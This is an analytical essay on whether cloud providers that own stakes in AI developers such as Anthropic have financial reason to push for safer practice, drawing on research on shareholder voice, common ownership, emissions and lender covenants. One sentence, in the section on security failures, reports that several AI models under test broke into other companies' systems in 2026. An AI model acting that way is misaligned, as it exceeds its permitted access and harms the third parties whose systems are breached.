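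*Behind the Scenes: The Corporate Governance Preferences of Institutional Investors* (McCahery, Sautner and Starks, 2015) reports a survey in which institutional investors saw speaking up and selling as complementary, and usually tried speaking up first. Unlike most investors, a locked-in owner can't fall back on selling if the company refuses its request.

A large shareholder may keep its shares and say nothing, as Hirschman's critics observed of unhappy employees. Edmans and Holderness call small shareholders "rationally passive" when acting would cost them more than their share of the benefit. A large shareholder can be passive for the same reason if its chance of success is low enough, or if it expects another large shareholder to act.

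A locked-in owner also has a financial reason not to complain publicly, because it cannot sell its shares before the complaint lowers their price. If Amazon publicly criticised Anthropic's safety practices and the shares fell 1 per cent from the offer price, Amazon would lose about $1.6 billion on its shares. It could avoid this loss by saying nothing, or by complaining privately if the complaint didn't leak.

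A shareholder may be more tempted to stay silent as the end of a lock-up approaches. The survey describes a model by Goldman and Strobl in which a shareholder may have to sell before investors learn what a company is worth. The shareholder then has a reason to keep the price up until it sells, particularly if the company's assets are complex and hard for outsiders to value. Similarly, if Amazon planned to start selling in 2027, it would have a reason to keep quiet about any problem that was unlikely to become public before it had sold.

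A shareholder with real influence may still use it badly. *Weak Governance by Informed Active Shareholders* (Goldman and Wang, 2021) models takeovers and finds that a shareholder who expects to trade on its information afterwards may support a deal that destroys value. Under some conditions, giving this shareholder more influence makes the company worse off.

### When the harm falls on people outside the company

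In all these examples the repair makes the company more valuable. A safety measure may instead cost the company money and mainly benefit other people. Broccardo, Hart and Zingales (2022), in *Exit versus Voice*, studied this situation using pollution. A company can spend an amount d to avoid harm of h to the public, and it should do so, for society's sake, if h is greater than d. Each investor gives other people's welfare some weight λ, where zero means complete selfishness and one means caring about a stranger's dollar as much as one's own. An investor who owns a fraction a of the company votes to spend the money if

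λ × [h − (1 − a) × d] > a × d

The left-hand side is λ times the net benefit to everyone else, including the other shareholders, who pay the rest of the cost. The right-hand side is what the investor personally loses.

Broccardo and colleagues apply this to the chemical company DuPont, which in 1984 polluted the Ohio River with a toxic chemical instead of incinerating it. Incineration would have cost $19 million and prevented $350 million of harm. The Bronfman family owned about 20 per cent of DuPont, so its share of the cost would have been $3.8 million, and it would have favoured incineration only if it valued a dollar to others at more than about one cent. For an investor with $500,000 spread across the whole US stock market, the share of the cost would have been 19 cents and the threshold less than a billionth of a dollar. The calculation for the family is hypothetical, and Broccardo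 and colleagues have no evidence that the family took part in the decision.

Broccardo and colleagues conclude that if most investors care even slightly about others, a binding vote gives the best result for society. Selling works less well, because selfish investors buy many of the shares that others refuse to hold. If half of all investors avoid polluters, a polluter's value falls by only half the cost of cleaning up. If every company faced DuPont's choice, nobody would sell in protest unless some investors valued a dollar of benefit to others at more than about 4 cents to themselves. Selling does better only when most investors are completely selfish, because a vote then achieves nothing, while selling may persuade some companies, though never all, to clean up.

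The 14 per cent holder, unlike a small investor, has enough at stake to campaign for a repair that raises the company's value. But it also has more reason than a small investor to oppose a safety measure that protects outsiders and lowers the company's value, because it bears 14 per cent of the loss.

The favourable result for voting also depends on assumptions that do not hold for Amazon and Google as shareholders in Anthropic. Broccardo and colleagues assume a binding vote, but both companies own non-voting shares. The voters in the model are people with small, diversified holdings, while Amazon is a corporation whose managers would have to act on the wishes of its own shareholders. Everyone in the model also knows the size of the harm and the cost of preventing it, but nobody can state either with confidence for a new AI system. Amazon can still press Anthropic privately. Broccardo and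 colleagues cite studies in which socially responsible funds succeeded through private pressure, but their own result covers only votes.

By their argument, Amazon might even do more for safety by selling. The buyers would get the votes that Amazon lacks, and many of them would probably be funds that invest for millions of small savers. If the funds voted as those savers wished, they would be more willing than Amazon to accept a lower profit for a safer model. This would matter only if ordinary shareholders' votes could decide such a question at Anthropic.

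## Whether providers gain from safer developers

In these models, investors make money from a company only through its shares. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also rent servers to the developers they invest in, sell those developers' models and compete with them. A safety measure can therefore raise the value of their shares and still leave them worse off. Premise 4, that providers would speak up for safer practice, depends on whether the gains exceed the losses.

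### Four roles in one sum

Amazon has four roles in its dealings with Anthropic. As a shareholder, it gains when Anthropic becomes more valuable. As a supplier, it gains when Anthropic rents more servers. As a distributor, it sells Claude to its own cloud customers, bills them, keeps a fee and passes the rest on to Anthropic. As a rival, it may win customers who leave Claude.

The cloud providers' role as distributors has grown quickly. Sales through Amazon, Google and Microsoft made up 48 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11 per cent in 2023 (Alba, Torrence and Day, 2026, *Anthropic relies on rival Google, Amazon, Microsoft for 48% of revenue*). Business Standard reported that the cloud companies kept about 16 per cent of these sales in 2025.

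With these roles included, the condition for speaking up, p × a × G > c, becomes

p × (a × G + m × R + S) > c

R is the change in what the developer spends on the provider's compute. The margin m is the provider's profit on each dollar of compute it sells to the developer. S is the effect on the rest of the provider's business, including its fees from selling the developer's models and its sales of its own models.

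In an invented example, a developer could delay a new model for more testing. The delay would add $20 billion to the developer's long-run value by preventing an accident that would drive customers away. A provider with 14 per cent of the shares would gain $2.8 billion. But the developer would also buy $10 billion less compute from this provider, which at a 35 per cent margin would reduce the provider's profit by $3.5 billion. If S is zero, the provider would lose $0.7 billion overall, so it would oppose the delay. A pension fund with the same stake would support the delay because it has no compute sales to lose.

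The provider would need to own 17.5 per cent of the developer to break even. The table applies the same invented figures to the actual stakes, assuming in each case that the provider bears all $10 billion of lost sales.

| Provider and developer | Stake | Gain on the stake | Gain after lost compute profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft in OpenAI | 24% | $4.8 billion | $1.3 billion |
| Amazon in Anthropic, with all notes | 23.8% | $4.8 billion | $1.3 billion |
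| Amazon in Anthropic, shares only | 14.7% | $2.9 billion | –$0.6 billion |
| Google in Anthropic | 13.7% | $2.7 billion | –$0.8 billion |
| Nvidia in Anthropic | About 0.9% | $0.2 billion | –$3.3 billion |

Counting Amazon's notes changes whether it gains from a safer developer. The notes gain nearly as much as shares when Anthropic's price rises, so 23.8 per cent, which includes them, is probably the better measure of Amazon's interest. Nvidia has so small a stake that it would judge almost any delay by the effect on its chip sales.

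The $10 billion loss may also be an overestimate. If the developer buys the same compute a year later, and a year's wait costs the provider 10 per cent, the provider loses only about $350 million of profit. Every provider in the table except Nvidia would then support the delay. The loss is also smaller while compute is scarce, because the provider can rent the idle servers to someone else.

Amazon's contract with Anthropic further protects Amazon, because a delay reduces Amazon's revenue only if Anthropic would have spent more than its minimum commitment. This gives Amazon less reason to oppose a delay, but it gives Anthropic more reason to avoid one, since Anthropic would be paying for idle servers.

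Some safety measures increase compute sales. Developers need more compute to run more tests, or to run a second model that checks the first one's answers for signs of misuse. A provider can profit from selling that compute and still oppose delaying a release.

S can be positive or negative. If a delay cost the developer $5 billion of sales through the provider's cloud, the provider would lose about $800 million in fees, but some of those customers might buy the provider's own model instead. The provider's share price could also drop if investors thought the provider was falling behind in AI. The *Harvard Law Review*'s *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025) notes that Microsoft's shares fell in 2023 on news that OpenAI's board had dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Samsung lost more than $120 billion of market value as investors worried that it was losing the AI race. Neither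 episode isolates the effect of a safety measure, but both give a provider's managers reason to fear looking slow.

A provider's safety advice is also harder to trust when the provider competes with the developer. If Google urged Anthropic to hold back a model, Google's Gemini might gain customers as a result, so Anthropic could not easily tell whether the concern was sincere. Anthropic already warns investors that the cloud companies can see its prices and commercial terms, and it may be reluctant to show them its test results as well.

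### Which failures cost the provider money

Providers gain most clearly from developers' better security. A developer's models run on the provider's machines, often in the same data centres as other customers' data. If a thief stole a model from those machines, or a model under test broke into other companies' systems, as several did in 2026, cloud customers might blame the provider. AWS takes in roughly $180 billion a year, so a breach that drove away 1 per cent of its business would cost Amazon $1.8 billion in annual revenue, or about $630 million in profit at the example's 35 per cent margin. Amazon would have this reason to care about Anthropic's security even if it owned no shares.

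Providers can also face legal claims. A bank that buys Claude through Amazon's cloud has a contract with Amazon, and it may seek compensation from Amazon if the model leaks its records. How much Amazon would owe depends on the contract and the court. Shareholders made a similar argument when they asked Alphabet, Google's parent company, for formal board oversight of AI. They cited a settlement between Alphabet and its shareholders as a sign of what weak oversight can cost. Their proposal is in *Formal Oversight of AI Development and Deployment at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, from the Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI), a network of investors that keeps a database of such proposals.

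A regulator might also take a model off the market after an accident. The provider would then lose fees and compute sales, and its shares in the developer would fall in value. This gives the provider a reason to want accidents prevented, but it could also protect itself by lobbying for weaker rules or helping to conceal an accident.

A reputation for safety could also bring in customers. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, argue that a hospital or bank can use AI in real decisions only as fast as it can defend those decisions to patients or regulators. A developer that can show who checked its system would therefore sell to such buyers first. If so, a provider would gain as shareholder, supplier and distributor. The paper offers no sales figures to support this, and concedes that the effect depends on buyers asking who checked the system and acting on the answer.

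Many other harms would cost a provider little. *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance* (McDonnell and Rozenshtein, 2024) describes harms ranging from bad health advice to one user, through disinformation, surveillance and job losses, to weapons of mass destruction and AI agents that harm humanity as a whole. It calls AI safety "one giant negative externality", meaning that most of the harm falls on people who are neither buyers nor sellers. For example, a voter misled by AI-written propaganda has no contract with Amazon and would struggle to prove which model wrote it.

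In an extreme disaster, a provider could lose far less than the total harm. Suppose a model has a 1 per cent chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, an expected cost to the world of $100 billion. If the disaster made Anthropic worthless, Amazon would lose at most $289 billion on its stake, the value of its shares and notes at the offer price, so its expected loss would be $2.9 billion. Amazon would have reason to spend up to that amount to remove the danger, about 3 per cent of the expected cost to the world. Damage to Amazon's shops and data centres would raise the figure, but it would still fall well short of $100 billion unless Amazon bore a large part of the world's losses.

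### Owners of several rivals

Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia each own part of both OpenAI and Anthropic. When one developer rushes out a model, it may take customers from the other and lead it to cut testing to catch up. An investor that owns part of both, called a common owner, shares in the first developer's gain but also bears part of the second's loss, so it has less to gain from a race than an owner of only one.

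Competition researchers first studied common owners within single industries, such as airlines. In *Externalities and the Common Owner* (2020), Madison Condon extended this work to the whole stock market. Large investment funds own a slice of nearly every listed company, so if one company harms others, the funds lose money on their shares in the harmed companies. Condon argued that the funds should press the company causing the harm to stop, with climate change as the main case. In *Systematic Stewardship* (2022), Jeffrey Gordon argued that such funds should focus on risks to the whole market, because they cannot remove these risks by spreading their money across more companies.

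Suppose a fund owns 1 per cent of every listed company, and a developer takes a shortcut that adds $10 billion to its value but causes $30 billion of losses at banks and hospital chains. The fund gains $100 million on the developer and loses $300 million on the banks and hospital chains, so it should oppose the shortcut even if the developer's other shareholders welcome it.

A shareholder in two developers could also ask both to slow down, which might succeed where neither would slow down alone. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, the leaders of the largest developers said in September 2026 that progress was too fast and that none of them could slow down alone. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that Anthropic takes the same position in its prospectus, where it agrees to admit outside evaluators but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too. However,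 competition law may forbid a shareholder to arrange such an agreement.

The argument is much weaker when the stakes are unequal. Suppose Anthropic could gain $10 billion in value by releasing a model early, and OpenAI would lose $12 billion in customers and in the cost of catching up. An investor with 10 per cent of each would lose $200 million overall and would want Anthropic to wait. Amazon owns 14.7 per cent of Anthropic, excluding its notes. If it also owned 5 per cent of OpenAI, it would gain $1.47 billion on Anthropic and lose $0.6 billion on OpenAI, so it would favour the early release. It would want Anthropic to wait only if it owned more than 12.25 per cent of OpenAI.

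Microsoft's holdings are even more lopsided. It has 24 per cent of OpenAI, while its promised $5 billion would have bought about 1.4 per cent of Anthropic at the valuation of roughly $350 billion given in Storyboard18's *Anthropic prepares for 2026 IPO as AI rivalry intensifies* (2025). Later share issues would have reduced the Anthropic stake. With these holdings, Microsoft would lose about $2.7 billion if Anthropic rushed and gain about $2.2 billion if OpenAI rushed instead, so it would want Anthropic to be careful and OpenAI to be fast.

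Nvidia has small stakes in both developers, 1 per cent of Anthropic and an assumed 3 per cent of OpenAI, and would lose $260 million on its shares if Anthropic rushed. But if the race led the two developers to order $2 billion more of Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia kept half of that as profit, it would gain $740 million overall. A shareholder that also sells compute can therefore profit from a race even when the race reduces the value of the developers it partly owns.

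*Who Can Say No?* similarly argues that the capital in Anthropic's compute agreements, hundreds of billions of dollars, "bets on speed" and will keep the companies from slowing down. That seems too strong as a claim about every provider, because a supplier that gets paid even when its servers sit idle can wait. The claim fits better where the developer has not yet committed to a purchase and the supplier hopes to sell it more compute.

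A common owner's loss from an accident at one developer also depends on how the accident affects the other. If customers move to the other developer, the owner recovers part of its loss and has less reason to prevent the accident. If governments respond by restricting the whole industry, the owner loses on both holdings. Common owners should therefore care most about accidents that would discredit all developers.

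Even a perfectly balanced owner counts only the harm that reaches its own investments. The funds Condon and Gordon discuss own shares in hospitals, insurers and shops, so their losses cover much of the economy, while Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia have their own businesses and stakes in some AI companies. Neither kind of owner loses anything when a scam harms someone such as a pensioner without shares, unless the loss eventually reduces some company's profits.

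### Drift towards profit

OpenAI and Anthropic both gave their boards unusual freedom to put safety ahead of profit. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales use the term "amoral drift" for their theory of how companies lose such commitments. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* summarises the process as beginning with shareholders who care about other people but feel responsible for a harm only to the extent that their own vote decides it.

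Suppose shares in a clean company trade at $10, and a bidder who plans to pollute offers $12. A shareholder with a hundred shares would pay $1,000 to avoid causing the pollution. But if this shareholder's decision has only a one in a million chance of determining the outcome, avoiding the pollution is worth a tenth of a cent to them, against a profit of $200. The shareholder sells, and so do the others. A board that expects this will start polluting first, to raise the share price and deter the bidder. Hart and Zingales add that many boards believe the law requires them to maximise profit, so a company can start polluting even without a bidder.

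OpenAI and Anthropic were both private companies without many small shareholders when the *Harvard Law Review* chapter appeared. The chapter argues that the danger at both came from "superstakeholders", employees and suppliers who own valuable stakes and whom the company cannot do without. An ordinary shareholder can only complain or sell, but engineers can walk out together and a cloud provider can withhold servers. The chapter argues that the two developers therefore guarded against the wrong group when they protected their boards from shareholders. Its main evidence is Altman's return to OpenAI in 2023 with the backing of employees and Microsoft, and it describes its own account of the board's motives as speculation.

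Its argument about suppliers depends on how the developer pays them. A supplier that is owed money wants a stable customer, while one paid in shares gains from any large success and may accept more risk. Suppose a developer is worth $100 billion if it proceeds carefully. If it rushes, it has an even chance of being worth $240 billion or going bankrupt. A supplier with 10 per cent of the shares expects $12 billion from rushing and $10 billion from care, so it prefers to rush. If the developer also owes it $7 billion and would pay nothing in bankruptcy, the supplier would lose an average of $3.5 billion of that debt by rushing. This is more than the $2 billion it expects to gain on its shares, so it prefers care.

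Providers hold both shares in developers and debt owed by them. Microsoft's stake in OpenAI, however, is worth well over ten times what OpenAI owes it, so the shares probably determine whether Microsoft gains from a safer OpenAI. Large purchase commitments work more like debt, because the developer can honour them only if it survives.

The chapter considers ways to change these incentives. A company could give employees more shares if it met safety goals over three years. It could also borrow at a low interest rate, with debt that converts into shares if the founders abandon their mission. The conversion would dilute the stakes of everyone who had pushed them to abandon it, including a provider. But the share awards would require a safety measure that is hard to manipulate, and some dangers take longer than three years to appear. The debt would be hard to sell because few investors accept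 a low return for the sake of a mission.

### What the providers' own shareholders ask for

The funds that Condon and Gordon describe also own shares in Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet, and could press those companies to use their influence over developers. In the United States, shareholders can put proposals to a vote at a company's annual meeting. Most of these only advise the board, but a large vote in favor can embarrass it.

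Shareholders of US companies voted on 13 proposals about AI in the first half of 2026. Support for AI proposals averaged 7.8 per cent, down from 10.4 per cent a year earlier (Mishra, *2026 U.S. Proxy Season in Focus*, 2026). Average support at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta together fell from 21.4 per cent in 2024 to 9.8 per cent in 2025 and 7.6 per cent in 2026, according to *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) by Glass Lewis, which advises investors on how to vote. The table also includes results that Microsoft published from its 2025 meeting.

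| Company and year | What the proposal asked for | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2025 | Report on data operations in human rights hotspots | 27.5% |
| Microsoft, 2025 | Report on human rights checks | 26.3% |
| Microsoft, 2025 | Report on oversight of AI data usage | 13.4% |
| Microsoft, 2025 | Report on AI tools for oil and gas production | 8.8% |
| Amazon, 2026 | Report on data centres, AI and emissions targets | 18.4% |
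| Amazon, 2026 | AI advisory council with a focus on workers | 0.001% |
| Alphabet, 2026 | Report on risks in the sourcing of AI data | 12.3% |
| Alphabet, 2026 | Formal AI oversight by the audit committee | 3.7% |

An earlier Microsoft proposal on AI data sourcing did better, with 36.2 per cent, according to PRI's *Report on AI Data Sourcing Accountability*.

Alphabet's vote totals understate support among its outside investors. Its founders held 52.9 per cent of the votes in 2026, through shares with ten votes each. If they opposed every proposal and all shareholders voted, the 3.7 per cent support for audit committee oversight was about 8 per cent of the remaining votes, and the 12.3 per cent support on data sourcing was about 26 per cent. Even on this count, most outside investors rejected both proposals. Glass Lewis suggests that investors dislike overriding a board without a clear problem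 and a sensible remedy, and that some may think audit committees already have too much to do.

Hardly any of the proposals concern the developers that the providers part-own; most deal with the providers' own data, emissions, workers and customers. The four on the ballot at Microsoft's meeting on 8 December 2026 cover climate reporting, human rights checks, data operations in conflict regions and separating the roles of chair and chief executive, according to *Microsoft Aktie*. The human rights proposal concerns whether customers such as armed forces misuse Microsoft's AI and cloud services, not how OpenAI does its testing. Its backers hold more than $300 million of Microsoft shares, up from $80 million the year before, according to *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026) by Investor Advocates for Social Justice.

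A June 2026 proposal at Alphabet on how the company oversees governments' use of its cloud and AI drew support from larger investors. Nolan (2026) reported in *World's largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight* that its backers included Norway's sovereign wealth fund and a coalition managing $1.15 trillion. But the coalition directly held only about $2.2 billion of Alphabet shares, or 0.05 per cent of the company, and its members did not expect to win.

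Getting such proposals to a vote has also become harder. The staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US stock market regulator, stopped ruling on most disputes over which proposals a company may leave off the ballot. Four of the twelve proposals Amazon tried to exclude in 2025 still reached the ballot, but none of the seven it tried to exclude in 2026 did. Microsoft, however, has agreed to preserve its shareholders' right to make proposals through 2027 (Holloway, 2026, *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027*).

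*Who Can Say No?*, published in October 2026, asks large asset managers, pension funds and sovereign wealth funds to put three questions to AI developers and to every company they own that uses the developers' systems. The first is who inside the organisation can stop a dangerous decision, and who answers for approving it. The second is who outside checks the decision, and what they can do if they disagree. The third is what happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it. The paper accepts only answers that contain a named person, a date, a number that others can measure, and either a power to stop that someone has used or tested or an admission that nobody has done so.

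The funds should then publish which companies have answered, and vote accordingly. According to the paper, legal exposure would give this force, because trustees who ignored a publicly identified danger could not later claim they were unaware of it. The paper does not show that a court would hold them liable. Three of its four authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they may gain if companies adopt the idea.

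A fund could put the same questions to Amazon about Anthropic. With 5 per cent of Amazon, the fund would indirectly own about 0.7 per cent of Anthropic, so a repair that made Anthropic $500 million more valuable would bring the fund less than $4 million. If the repair also prevented $30 billion of losses at other companies, and the fund owned 5 per cent of those too, it would avoid $1.5 billion of losses. A broad fund therefore has a much stronger reason than Amazon to want the repair. But it would have to persuade Amazon's managers, who also have an interest in renting out servers.

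## What large holders and lenders have changed in other industries

Amazon and Google would find it slow or difficult to leave Anthropic, and some investors, lenders and customers in other industries are in a similar position. An index fund has to keep a company's shares while the company is in the index the fund copies. A bank may have to wait years for repayment of a five-year loan, and a chipmaker may depend on one supplier for its most advanced machines. Economists have measured what some of these parties changed, mostly at airlines, oil companies and ordinary corporate borrowers.

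### What investors report doing

McCahery and colleagues surveyed 143 institutional investors in 2012 and 2013. Over the previous five years, 63 per cent had talked with a company's managers, and 45 per cent had met directors without the managers present. Only 16 per cent had submitted a shareholder proposal, and 13 per cent had publicly criticised a company. Forty-nine per cent had sold shares in protest over poor performance, and 39 per cent had done so over poor governance.

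Laura Starks, who helped run the survey, explained in the McCombs School of Business's *The Threat of Exit* that managers talk more freely when they know an investor will not go public. Almost five times as many investors had talked privately as had criticised in public. If compute providers behave the same way, the lack of public criticism over safety is weak evidence that they have said nothing.

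The survey is also a rough test of whether owners who cannot sell put more pressure on companies. It listed 11 kinds of pressure, and the average investor had used three. Investors who typically held shares for more than two years had used about 1.6 more kinds than those who held them for six months to two years. Investors who cared a lot about being able to sell quickly had used fewer. Both results fit Bhide's argument that easy selling discourages oversight.

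However, investors with more of their money in index funds, which cannot sell at will, seemed to use slightly fewer kinds of pressure, though the evidence is weak. Investors who had sold in protest had also spoken up more than those who had not. Patient investors therefore seem to speak up more, but investors who are unable to sell may not.

The investors' most common reasons for not challenging companies were that the benefits or their stakes were too small, or that they had too few staff for too many companies. None of these reasons applies to a provider that has invested tens of billions of dollars in one developer. Business ties are a more relevant obstacle. McCahery and colleagues cite studies in which investors were less willing to challenge companies they did business with, or hoped to, although other studies found no effect on votes.

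The survey's main weakness is its sample. Only about 4.3 per cent of the investors invited took part, and many of those came through governance conferences and personal contacts, so the answers overrepresent investors who like to intervene. The survey also records what investors did, but not whether the companies changed.

### Airfares and owners who ask for nothing

Large owners may change a company's conduct without making any request. Azar, Schmalz and Tecu (2017), in *Anti-Competitive Effects of Common Ownership*, a study that the *Journal of Finance* published in 2018, examined US airlines that had many of the same large shareholders. Such owners gain little when one airline cuts its fares to win passengers from another. For each route, the study measured common ownership by adding up, over every pair of airlines,

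s₁ × s₂ × λ

where s₁ and s₂ are the two airlines' shares of the passengers and λ is the weight that one airline's managers give to the other's profits because the two have owners in common. The sum counts each pair twice, once from each airline's side. If two airlines each carry half the passengers and λ is 0.4 both ways, the measure is 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.2. With entirely separate owners it is zero.

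Azar and colleagues estimated that airfares on the average route were 3 to 7 per cent higher than they would have been if the airlines had separate owners. To better test whether common ownership caused the difference, they also studied the fund manager BlackRock's purchase of its rival Barclays Global Investors in 2009. Airline shares made up a tiny part of that deal, so expected airfares can hardly have motivated it. On this evidence, common ownership raised fares by 10 to 12 per cent. The owners did not need to ask for higher fares, because managers can avoid the effort of competing hard if no large shareholder demands it.

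In *Common Ownership Does Not Have Anticompetitive Effects in the Airline Industry* (2022), Dennis, Gerardi and Schenone objected that the measure moves whenever passenger shares move, even if nobody buys or sells an airline's stock. The link to fares remained when they combined real passenger shares with made-up ownership, but disappeared when they combined real ownership with fixed passenger shares. The link also weakened when they changed the treatment of bankrupt airlines, and at least one major airline was bankrupt in half of the quarters from 2001 to 2014.

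Azar and colleagues replied in *A Refutation of "Common Ownership Does Not Have Anti-Competitive Effects in the Airline Industry"* (2022) that their critics had not really held passenger shares fixed. Suppose two airlines each carry half of a route's passengers and one leaves. The critics set the departing airline's share to zero but left the other's at 50 per cent instead of raising it to 100, so their measure still changed with the number of airlines. After correcting this, Azar and colleagues found that changes in ownership predicted higher fares, more strongly than in their first study.

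The correction does not settle how to measure an owner's control, which the original study based on voting rights. Dennis and colleagues found no reliable link between common ownership and fares when they assumed that owners exert influence through private talks or the threat to sell. Amazon and Google have no votes at Anthropic, so the airline result may not apply to them even if it is correct.

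A newer study changes the result for the largest owners. Azar and Vives (2025), in *Revisiting the Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership*, point out that index funds own hotels, shops and banks as well as airlines, and that companies in other industries gain when airlines expand. In their model, an airline's markup over its costs is proportional to

s + (1 − s) × λ(inside) − λ(outside)

where s is its share of the passengers, λ(inside) is the weight it gives to other airlines' profits and λ(outside) the weight it gives to profits in other industries. For an airline with half of a route and no common owners, the expression equals 0.5. If λ(inside) is 0.4, it rises to 0.7. If λ(outside) is also 0.4, it falls to 0.3, so the airline charges less than it would with separate owners.

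Airfares were lower where BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, the three largest index fund managers, owned more of the competing airlines, and higher where other shareholders owned more. The result for the three managers was statistically significant in only some versions of the test. Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia, whose stakes are concentrated in AI, look more like the other shareholders.

### Index funds, pension funds and carbon emissions

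Higher fares benefit the airlines' owners. Pollution is a closer parallel to AI safety, because most of the harm falls on outsiders. *The Big Three and Corporate Carbon Emissions Around the World* (Ormazabal, Azar and colleagues, 2020; published in a journal in 2021) studied companies' emissions from 2005 to 2018 and their meetings with the three index fund managers. BlackRock alone met directors or executives of 1,458 companies in the year to June 2019. The three managers concentrated on large companies with high emissions in which they had substantial stakes.

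Companies in which the three managers' combined holding was one standard deviation larger later had emissions about 2 per cent lower. According to IESE Insight, the pattern began at holdings of only 3 to 4 per cent. It was stronger where meetings were more likely and in later years, after the managers had made public environmental commitments.

Funds might simply own more of the companies that were already cutting emissions. To check this, Ormazabal and colleagues used the Russell 1000, an index of the largest US companies, and the Russell 2000, which covers the next largest. Companies ranked close to the boundary are much alike, but those that land in the Russell 2000 tend to get more index fund money. Their emissions fell afterwards. However, companies near the boundary are not the biggest polluters, and Kahn, Matsusaka and Shu (2024) note in *Divestment and Engagement* that the test leaves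 out giants such as Exxon.

*Doing Good by Doing Nothing?* (Goyal, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) disputes that the funds' requests caused the cuts. It compared 988 companies that joined 55 newly created indexes in 30 countries with similar companies that did not. Within three years, the companies that joined emitted 12.9 tonnes less carbon dioxide per $1 million of revenue. Among the heaviest emitters, the fall was 79.4 tonnes. Yet shareholder proposals, voting and the holdings of the three big managers had not changed.

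Goyal and colleagues attribute the fall to the way index funds trade. These funds do not sell when a company reports a bad quarter, so share prices fell about 30 per cent less after disappointing earnings at companies in the new indexes. Managers could then spend on cleaner equipment that reduced profits at first, and profits did fall. The size of the effect is surprising, since index funds' holdings rose by only 0.36 percentage points. More than a third of the companies were Japanese, so the effect may differ elsewhere.

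This suggests that a locked-in owner could help safety just by keeping its shares. If Amazon doesn't sell after Anthropic delays a model, the delay may hurt the share price less, and Anthropic's managers may be more willing to test for longer. But Anthropic has been publicly listed since November 2026, so other investors can sell if it delays a model. A patient shareholder also does nothing to stop a rival from releasing its model first.

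Kahn and colleagues found stronger evidence that owners' wishes matter. They matched 29 US state pension funds to 5,241 industrial sites belonging to 685 companies, from 2010 to 2021, and counted a fund as green if Democrats controlled it. Elections changed who controlled some funds, and others had to buy shares to restore their planned mix of assets after their property or private investments had grown. Neither change was related to a particular company's emissions.

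A company's sites emitted about 3 per cent less over four years for each extra percentage point of the company that green pension funds owned. When other pension funds bought more, emissions stayed level or rose. The cuts were larger with green funds known for talking to managers. Green owners cast no more hostile votes and brought no more proposals than other owners did. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the funds probably persuaded companies in private, though they call this part of the evidence suggestive.

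Political party is a crude measure of a fund's preferences, and the data cover only sites in the United States. The companies also cut emissions mainly by running their dirtiest plants less. If other companies then made up the lost electricity, total emissions fell by less than the study's figures imply. A safety request could likewise achieve less than it appears to if a developer delayed a risky model and its customers bought an equally risky one elsewhere.

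### Three seats on Exxon's board

A very small shareholder, the hedge fund Engine No. 1, began the best-known attempt to change an oil company. It spent $35 million on Exxon shares, according to *The Revolution That Wasn't* (2024) from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. Hart Energy put the fund's stake at $50 million by the vote in May 2021, about 0.02 per cent of a company worth nearly $250 billion. According to Van Wert's *The Campaign to Reenergize ExxonMobil* (2021), the fund wanted Exxon to change its strategy and where it invested. The fund asked shareholders to elect four new directors.

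Engine No. 1 won because much larger owners voted with it. BlackRock owned 6.7 per cent of Exxon and supported three of the four candidates, and Vanguard and State Street together owned another 13.9 per cent, according to Morningstar's *Exxon Battle Was About More Than Board Seats* (2021). Fortune reported that Vanguard also backed the campaign. The three owned about a thousand times as much of Exxon as Engine No. 1 did. Two firms that advise investors on voting also recommended some of the candidates. Many shareholders were unhappy with Exxon's weak returns, so their concern for the climate did not conflict with their financial interests.

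Exxon began making concessions before shareholders voted. It set up a business to sell low-carbon technology, agreed to publish more about its emissions and, according to *Was the Exxon Fight a Bellwether?* (2021), appointed three directors of its own choosing after consulting another investor. It also spent tens of millions of dollars on publicity against Engine No. 1's campaign. Shareholders then elected three of Engine No. 1's candidates to the twelve-member board.

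The later effects are harder to judge. Andrew Logan of Ceres, an environmental investor network, told Sustainable Investor two years later that the new board had materially changed Exxon's approach. He said that for 20 years the company had refused to set even a simple target for cutting emissions and had not let its largest investors meet the board. But in May 2024 Exxon completed its $60 billion purchase of Pioneer Natural Resources, which more than doubled its output in the Permian Basin, the oil region in Texas. Mindful Money's *The Exxon shareholder revolt made worldwide news* quotes a *New York Times* verdict of "negligible results", though Mindful Money advocates ethical investment.

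Exxon is a single case, and nobody knows what it would have done without Engine No. 1's campaign. The campaign changed who sat on Exxon's board and who could talk to the board, but it did not stop Exxon from expanding its main business. Charlie Penner, who ran the campaign, said in a *Q&A* with Inside Climate News that a company with a $30 billion project that relies on decades of demand will fight hard to sustain that demand. A developer that has promised to buy hundreds of billions of dollars of compute may resist slower releases for the same reason.

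### Lenders after a broken promise

Banks have no votes in the companies that borrow from them, but they write conditions, called covenants, into their loans. Some require the borrower to send accounts on time or forbid it to sell important assets. Financial covenants set limits that the borrower must usually meet every quarter, such as a maximum ratio of debt to cash flow. If the borrower breaks one, the bank may demand the whole loan back, even if the borrower has made every payment.

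Nini, Smith and Sufi (2009), in *Creditor Control Rights, Corporate Governance, and Firm Value*, collected the loan covenant violations that US public companies reported from 1996 to 2008. In the version published in 2012, they found that 10 to 20 per cent of companies were in violation in any given year. Most violators were far from bankruptcy. Those with a credit rating typically had a grade at which about 1 per cent of companies miss a payment within a year.

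When a borrower violates the terms of a loan, banks rarely demand their money back. They nearly always forgive the violation and ask for something in return. In September 2005, a company called Digital Generation Systems had more debt than its loan terms allowed. Its lenders issued a waiver, but they cut its credit line from $15 million to $4.5 million, raised the interest rate by one percentage point and halved the amount it could spend on equipment. They also began checking that spending every quarter instead of every year. The company had very strong cash flow the following year.

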